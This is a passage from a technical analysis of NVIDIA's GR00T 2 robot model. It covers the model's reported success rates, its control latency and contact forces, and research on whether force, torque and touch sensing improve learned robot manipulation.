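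GENTO gives no success rate for the yogurt, and 虎嗅 does not name Marvin Pro in any of the results it reports. The nearest comparison is a chemistry task in which a robot had to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it. The robot learned this from human demonstrations, with no teleoperation for that task, and succeeded 65 percent of the time. In another test, a YAM robot arm assembled a toy truck with 60 percent success after training only on demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. NVIDIA calls this kind of transfer X-Adapt. The model still needs some general movement data for the receiving robot to learn how that robot's body works.

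The yogurt video is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a 65 percent success rate would have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three filmed attempts.

### Fifty new tasks

NVIDIA also tested how much task-specific data GR00T 2 needs. It chose 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed, although people or other robots in the training data may have done something similar. With no demonstrations of the task, the average success rate was 40 percent. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on one demonstration per task raised the rate to 71 percent, and using five raised it to 95 percent.

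Docca reports the first result differently, saying that 40 of the 50 tasks were completed at least once without demonstrations. This measure is more flattering because a task completed once counts as much as one completed on every attempt. The two figures are compatible. If every task had the same number of attempts, those 40 tasks must have succeeded about half the time on average, and the ten that never succeeded lowered the overall rate.

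Five demonstrations provided less than three minutes of robot data, an average of under 36 seconds each, so the tasks were short. Fine-tuning took about half an hour on an RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs. If the results hold for its own robot, a small laboratory could teach it a new task in an afternoon, which would be a large practical improvement.

A 95 percent success rate is high for a laboratory test but low for continuous work. If a job consists of ten such tasks, and each succeeds independently, the robot completes the whole job only about 60 percent of the time, so it has to notice and correct its mistakes.

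### A second model that checks the work

For longer jobs, NVIDIA placed a reasoning model above GR00T 2 to plan the steps and check the results. GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting. If a part falls or the work stops, the reasoning model can use other tools to deal with the problem before the assembly continues.

虎嗅 reports a test with three types of toy and 100 attempts to assemble each. GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 attempts per toy on its own, and in 97 or 98 with the reasoning model. The difference is too large to be chance. Even for the easiest toy, the normal margin of error gives an unaided success rate of 76 to 90 percent.

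Simple retries could account for most of the improvement. A robot that fails 16 percent of its attempts would fail twice in a row about 2.6 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 29 percent, it would need two retries to reach 2.4 percent. This assumes that the reasoning model detects every failure and that a failed attempt leaves the parts usable, which is usually true of a dropped plastic wheel but not of a crushed banana.

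General-purpose models can now also control robots directly. Fan opened NVIDIA's presentation by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers because of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the day NVIDIA launched GR00T 2, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks. According to Docca, GR00T 2 ranks among the top three on RoboDojo and three other benchmarks, but that ranking covers only vision-language-action and world action models.

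GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on RoboLab-120, another simulated benchmark, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. A specialised model is still useful because that speed is acceptable for checking whether a toy has all its wheels, but far too slow for catching a moving toy.

### What outsiders can use

NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video used to pretrain GR00T 2, about a quarter of the total. Other laboratories can train their own models on it, but it is not enough to reproduce GR00T 2.

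NVIDIA promised the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the code and the adaptation methods for December 2026. On 18 November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights still had no licence. The licence determines whether customers of a company such as Tianji can put the model into a commercial robot. NVIDIA released the code for N1.7 under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

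In the first days of December, it was unclear whether GR00T 2's weights and code had been released. NVIDIA included the model in an announcement of open models on 1 December, but the announcement's summary gives no release date for it. The same announcement includes Nemotron 4 Super, a language model due in early 2027, so a model's inclusion does not mean it is already available. Once the weights are available, a laboratory with a Marvin Pro and a suitable pair of hands could repeat the yogurt task and count the failures.

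Some companies already have access to GR00T 2. Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work. None of these projects has yet shown how reliably the model works over months in a factory.

### Why the arm still needs fast control

GR00T 2 is much faster than a general reasoning model but much slower than a joint's torque loop. A lighter version, GR00T 2 Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid with NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computer. The table shows how far a hand moving at 0.1 metres per second travels in that time, and in the time that other parts of a robot's control system take.

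| Process | Time | Distance at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra choosing an action | 18.56 s | 1.86 m |
| GR00T 2 Turbo making a prediction | 124 ms | 12.4 mm |
| Tianji joint responding at 160 Hz | 2.2 ms | 0.22 mm |
| M6 arm receiving a new command at 1 kHz | 1 ms | 0.1 mm |

Each prediction contains a series of actions, so the robot does not stop between predictions. In the *PointWAM* tests, GR00T N1.6 predicted 30 actions at a time, which would cover one second of movement at 30 actions per second. The arm can move smoothly, but the actions it is carrying out are based on an old image.

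Suppose the hand meets a rigid surface just as the camera takes a picture, and the plan did not anticipate the contact. The surface stops the hand, but the target keeps moving for 124 milliseconds and ends up 12.4 millimetres inside the surface. An impedance controller pulls the hand towards its target like a spring, so the force is

15,000 × 0.0124 = 186 N

at Tianji's maximum stiffness, and

500 × 0.0124 = 6.2 N

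at a soft setting. The first is roughly the weight of 19 kilograms, and the second is about the weight of 630 grams. If the contact comes just after the picture, the model may have to finish one prediction before it starts on an image that shows the contact. The delay then approaches 248 milliseconds, and both forces double.

A real arm might never reach 186 newtons. Exerting that force 0.6 metres from the shoulder requires 112 N·m of torque, about twice what Tianji's light arm needs to hold its full payload. The motors could reach their limit first, or a safety function could stop the arm, but either would interrupt the task.

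Torque sensors let the arm react without waiting for GR00T 2. With the shoulder threshold from the earlier collision example, a force of 3.3 newtons at the hand triggers a response. At a stiffness of 15,000 N/m, the spring reaches that force after deflecting 0.22 millimetres, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. If the controller stops the target 5 milliseconds later, the spring force levels off at about 11 newtons instead of 186. These figures exclude the brief additional shock of the first impact.

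NVIDIA's system for the G1 similarly uses a fast whole-body controller to carry out Turbo's predictions. A Marvin Pro may need its fast controller even more, because the standard version has the older Jetson AGX Orin, with about three-quarters of Thor's memory speed and much less computing power. A prediction on the Orin would take about 165 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit, and probably longer in practice. GENTO does not say whether the custom robot in NVIDIA's video had an Orin or a more powerful computer outside its body.

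A faster policy would shorten the delay but would not correct a position error. If the model estimates that a surface is lower than it is, a stiff arm presses too hard, no matter how often the model repeats the prediction.

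## Whether force sensing improves learned manipulation

A policy could correct a badly judged surface height if it received a reading of how hard the arm was pressing. In its Gizmodo article, GENTO calls force control the "missing layer" in robotics, and its argument combines three claims:

- Policies work more reliably on an arm that yields on contact.
- Policies succeed more often when they receive force readings.
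- Recordings that include force produce better models later.

Separate evidence is needed to show that an arm yields to contact, that its policy learned from force data, and that the policy uses force readings when it runs. An arm can yield without passing any force reading to the policy, and a policy can learn from force recordings and then run on a robot that has no force sensors.

### An arm that yields

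Most robot models predict motion targets and leave the force to the arm's controller (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, 2026). The controller's stiffness therefore determines how much damage a wrong target does. In the earlier insertion example, a soft setting cut the force on a misplaced pin from 30 newtons to 1, which is a good physical reason to expect a compliant arm to cause fewer jams and break fewer parts.

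There is less direct evidence here, because recent experiments mostly change what the policy receives and keep the controller the same, so they don't measure how much of the policy's success comes from compliance. *FAVLA* (2026) comes closest because it reports peak contact forces as well as success rates for gear assembly and box flipping. With cameras alone, the policy succeeded 63 and 50 percent of the time on the two tasks, with peak forces of 12.5 and 12.8 newtons. Training it to predict future force raised the success rate but did not lower the peak forces. They fell to 12.0 and 10.1 newtons when the researchers added a module that corrected the actions using high-frequency force readings. The complete system reduced the peak force in gear assembly to 7.6 newtons, about 40 percent less than with the camera-only policy.

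Gentle contact therefore seems to depend on reacting quickly. An impedance controller reacts faster than any policy, which supports GENTO's claim. However, *FAVLA* improved performance by correcting the policy's actions, so its result doesn't show how much a softer arm would have helped.

### Joint torque as an input

*TA-VLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of force as an input. It fine-tuned four versions of π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, for a two-armed ALOHA robot. One version had no torque information, one received current and past joint torques, one learned to predict future torques without receiving any, and one both received torques and learned to predict them. The table shows successes in 20 attempts.

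| Task | No torque | Torque readings | Torque prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a button | 5 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0 | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 0 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Unplugging a socket | 16 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Turning a door handle | 2 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Total out of 100 | 23 | 78 | 64 | 86 |

Without the torque readings, the second version succeeds 55 fewer times in 100 attempts. The readings help with the charger because a plug that has gone in looks much like one stuck against the socket on camera. A failed attempt causes small fluctuations in the torque readings and a successful one causes large spikes, so the robot with those readings could detect a failure and try again. A second model, RDT, improved almost as much when the researchers added both kinds of torque information, from 1 success to 15 with the charger and from 4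 to 16 with the button.

Torque information made almost no difference in ordinary tasks. In pouring, stacking cubes, pushing an object into position and opening a drawer, π0 succeeded 68 times out of 80 without it and 70 times with both kinds.

This is strong evidence that force is a useful input, but weaker evidence for Tianji's products, because the robot had no joint torque sensors. Zhang and colleagues calculated torque from motor current, the cheap method that dedicated sensors are meant to improve on. Those readings were good enough to detect a plug going in, but might not be for a thin connector that bends under a few newtons. Showing that would require running the same policy with each kind of reading.

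The result also depended heavily on where the torque entered the model, so a badly designed experiment could make a useful signal look worthless. When the researchers condensed the torque history into a single input for the part of π0 that generates actions, the robot plugged in the charger 16 times out of 20. When they fed the same input to the part that interprets images and text, it succeeded 3 times. On the button task, that second arrangement succeeded once, compared with 5 times for the model without torque.

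### Touch as an input

The largest recent comparison uses fingertip touch sensors instead of joint torque sensors. In *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on 26 tasks, 20 with Sharpa's hand and 6 with ROBOTERA's XHand 1. They work with Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics unit according to TechNode's *Ant Group's Robbyant open-sources tactile AI model for robot hands* (2026). Ant co-led Tianji's September funding round, so it has a financial interest in this kind of hardware. The paper does not name the arms the hands were mounted on.

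Each policy ran without touch readings, with raw touch readings, and with readings that a separate model, LingBot-Touch, had converted into a compact description of the contact. Each version ran 20 trials per task, for a total of 6,240 trials. Raw touch readings raised the average score by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the policy, and LingBot-Touch raised it by 14 to 25 points. The best policy, LingBot-VLA, went from 48 to 73 percent with LingBot-Touch.

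The paper calls these scores success rates, but they include partial credit. The zipper task is scored out of five points, and a robot earns three by lifting the pouch, reaching the slider and gripping it, before it moves the zipper. LingBot-VLA's score on this task rose from 11 to 55 percent, which is a large improvement, but a robot could score 55 percent while rarely closing the zipper.

Raw touch readings lowered the score in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations, 200 for most tasks. A touch sensor produces hundreds of numbers, most of them zero at any moment, and 200 examples are too few to learn which ones matter. On XHand 1, whose sensors LingBot-Touch had never been trained on, raw readings changed the policies' average scores by −2 to +5 points, while the converted readings raised them by 14 to 25.

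Touch sensing also helped the F-TAC Hand, which has sensors over 70 percent of its surface. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that the hand significantly outperformed versions without touch sensing in 600 real trials. These results support using fingertip sensors, which GENTO has not announced for its prototype. Torque sensors in the finger joints would probably provide only part of the benefit because they cannot locate a contact.

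### Tasks that gain and tasks that don't

The table gives LingBot-VLA's scores on a selection of tasks, in percent.

| Task and hand | No touch | Raw touch | With LingBot-Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejecting an SD card (Sharpa) | 34 | 72 | 64 |
| Pulling a spray trigger (Sharpa) | 43 | 60 | 88 |
| Sorting sponges by stiffness (Sharpa) | 38 | 56 | 73 |
| Sorting sponges by stiffness (XHand 1) | 68 | 50 | 65 |
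| Wiping a plate (Sharpa) | 74 | 81 | 83 |
| Separating stacked cups (Sharpa) | 95 | 70 | 98 |
| Moving an egg replica (XHand 1) | 65 | 29 | 66 |

Touch helps most when the event that determines success is hidden from the cameras, such as a latch releasing or a trigger reaching the end of its travel. The plugs, buttons and door handles in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. Touch helps little when an image shows whether the step has worked, as with stacking cubes, or when the policy already succeeds nearly every time.

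The evidence that force sensing helps with fragile objects is mixed. On the egg replica, it brought LingBot-VLA no real gain but improved another policy, π0.5, from 68 to 84 percent. The sponge results also differ between the two hands. With 20 trials per entry, some of these differences are chance, so the averages across tasks are more reliable than any single row.

### Why a policy can ignore force

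In a ten-second recording of someone plugging in a cable, the plug might touch the socket for one second. During the other nine, the force reading is close to zero and the images are enough to predict the next movement. A model that ignores force therefore makes nearly as few errors in training as one that uses it, so training does little to teach the model to use force. The model then fails when the plug touches the socket, which is when the task succeeds or fails.

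*ForceFlow* (2026) calls this kind of problem "modality masking" and splits the task into two stages, one for approaching the object and one for the contact. When the researchers also tried removing the camera images during contact, the robot failed every attempt at plugging, inserting and cleaning a vase. They made only ten attempts per task, so the true success rate could still be as high as a quarter. But force clearly did not replace vision, since it can show that a pin is jammed without showing which direction the hole is in.

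Readings also differ between robots. The same push on the hand produces more torque at the shoulder if the arm is long than if it is short. Converting torques into a force at the hand removes that difference but adds errors from the model of each arm's weight. Touch sensors vary even more, because some measure electrical resistance, some measure a magnetic field, and some film the inside of a soft fingertip.

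Han and colleagues measured how well recordings from one type of sensor help with another. With 228 hours of magnetic touch data, their model estimated fingertip force with an average error of 4.34 newtons. Adding 772 hours from other types of sensor reduced the error to 2.52 newtons. But 1,000 hours from a single type did better than a 1,000-hour mixture on seven of eight measurements. Data from other hardware therefore helps a company that has little of its own, but collecting more of its own works better if the company can do so.

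### Force in the training data

GENTO argues that a robot without force sensing cannot contribute useful data to training. The first half of this argument, that force recordings help later models, has good support. Zhang and colleagues' third version of π0 learned from recorded torques but received no torque readings while it worked. It succeeded 64 times out of 100, compared with 23 for the version without torque. Predicting the torque probably forced the model to distinguish movements that end in firm contact from similar ones that don't.

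The policy in *FD-VLA* (2026) learns from measured force during training, then estimates contact from images and the robot's own state when it runs. In 30 trials on each of three contact tasks, it had a higher average success rate than a version that received the actual sensor readings. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the raw signal. *ForceLDM* (2026) similarly trains a policy on future forces that it will not have when it runs. If these results hold more broadly, a developer might need force sensors only on the robots that collect data, which would favor Tianji's sales of data-collection arms over sales of its other products.

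Training on more hours of touch recordings also produces better policies, at least up to a point. On five tasks, LingBot-VLA scored 56 percent without touch. It scored 70 percent with a version of LingBot-Touch trained on 1,000 hours of recordings, 81 percent with 4,000 hours and 82 percent with 5,000. The last gain may be small because Han and colleagues used the smaller version of their model. A larger version kept improving on their measurements of contact.

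The other half of GENTO's argument is too strong. Two-thirds of the LingBot-Touch recordings came from people wearing touch-sensing gloves, with no robot involved. Robots without force sensors can also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues got their torque data from motor current.

A force-sensing arm's readings also capture brief impacts reliably only if the laboratory saves them often enough. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, the researchers recorded their Tianji arms 30 times a second and kept 10 samples a second for training. The impact in the earlier example of a hand striking clamped metal lasted 5.4 milliseconds, so 10 samples a second would miss it about 95 percent of the time, though they would still capture the steady push that follows. The policies in that paper command hand positions. GENTO's article does not compare a policy on Tianji arms with and without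 their torque readings.

### Whether GR00T 2 uses force

NVIDIA's GR00T 2 probably does not take force as an input. 虎嗅 lists no force readings among the model's training data or predictions, and the models it seems to be based on also suggest that it doesn't use force. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reported that NVIDIA had previewed a GR00T N2 based on research called DreamZero, and GR00T 2 appears to be the result. According to Tristram and colleagues, DreamZero neither receives nor predicts force, nor do GR00T N1.7 or Cosmos 3, a member of the family of video models that GR00T 2 builds on. NVIDIA could have added force since then.

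A model might still learn about force from video, since some of it is visible in a bending sponge or a straining hand. Tristram and colleagues tested this using videos with matching force measurements. They left each model unchanged and trained a very simple program to estimate the force of a contact from the model's internal results. The program could distinguish contact from no contact for nearly every model, but it could follow changes in force for few of them. They scored how well it followed these changes with a correlation, which is 1 if the estimate rises and falls exactly with the measurement and 0 if the two are unrelated. In close-up videos of people opening doors and drawers with an instrumented gripper, GR00T N1.7 scored 0.30, DreamZero 0.46 and the best model, a video encoder called V-JEPA, 0.53. On a larger and more varied set of robot recordings, the best score was 0.20.

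The amount of force was even harder to predict. V-JEPA accounted for at most 17 percent of the variation, and on the door and drawer videos most models did worse than a program that always guesses the average. Training on robot demonstrations did not reliably help. These scores are a lower limit, because a very simple program can miss information that a full policy would find. Even so, they make it unlikely that GR00T 2 learned how hard people press from 403,000 hours of human video.

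Tristram and colleagues then trained V-JEPA on the robot recordings with their measured forces. Its correlation on those recordings rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Without further training, it also reached 0.21 on the door and drawer videos, up from 0.03 before this training. Its predictions of the force's timing transferred to the new setting, but its predictions of the force's size in newtons did not, because the two datasets used different sensors and equipment.

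A laboratory could add torque readings to GR00T 2 when fine-tuning it, as Zhang and colleagues did with π0. *FAWAM* (2026) has already added force readings to a world action model, for wiping, peeling a cucumber and tipping a box. Its researchers used a Franka arm, which has a torque sensor in every joint, but still mounted a six-axis sensor at the wrist, perhaps to get a cleaner reading close to the tool. If so, joint torque sensors like Tianji's may not be enough for some of this research.

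### Doing without force sensing

Robots already perform many contact tasks with policies that receive only images and positions. GR00T 2's toy assembly is one example, if it works without force sensing. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) presents another system that learns mostly from human data. Its videos show a robot cracking an egg with one hand, pipetting, taping bundles of cable and solving a Rubik's cube. According to the company, most of the difficult skills needed less than an hour of robot data each.

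Genesis AI put much of its effort into control. It replaced the supplier's arm controller with its own, which includes impedance control. The average error when the hand traced a 15-centimetre circle fell from about 20 millimetres to 2, and the delay in a separate test fell from about 80 milliseconds to 9. These results support a version of the missing-layer argument in which the arm's controller matters more than the policy's inputs. However, Genesis AI's data gloves measure touch and its model can accept touch as an input, so the videos don't show what the robot can do with cameras alone.

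Position data also contains some information about force. If an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m and its hand stops 10 millimetres short of the target, the hand is pressing with about 5 newtons. A policy that receives both the target and the actual position can learn this relation without a force reading. With a stiffness of 15,000 N/m, the same push moves the hand only a third of a millimetre from its target, and friction or a small error in the arm's model can hide that difference. A soft arm therefore makes contact gentler and easier to detect from position.

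In Han and colleagues' simulations, an XHand 1 had to find, lift and hold objects without vision. Without touch sensing, it succeeded 75 percent of the time, presumably because fingers that stop early reveal where the object is. Adding raw touch data lowered the rate to 55 percent, while LingBot-Touch raised it to 88 percent. The gap was much wider on Sharpa's hand, which succeeded 34 percent of the time without touch and 85 percent with LingBot-Touch. Neither hand could balance a rolling ball on a tray without touch.

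Soft fingertips are the cheapest substitute. If a rubber pad with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m sits in front of an arm set to 15,000 N/m, the two springs in a row have a combined stiffness of

1 / (1/15,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 1,760 N/m

The 2-millimetre error in the insertion example then produces 3.5 newtons instead of 30. The pad needs no calibration, but it can compress only so far. In the earlier GR00T 2 example, the target moved 12.4 millimetres into a surface before the next prediction. To absorb that, the pad would have to compress by 11 millimetres, which is more than most fingertips can. The pad also gives the policy no signal when a plug clicks into place, and torque readings made the biggest difference for events of this kind.
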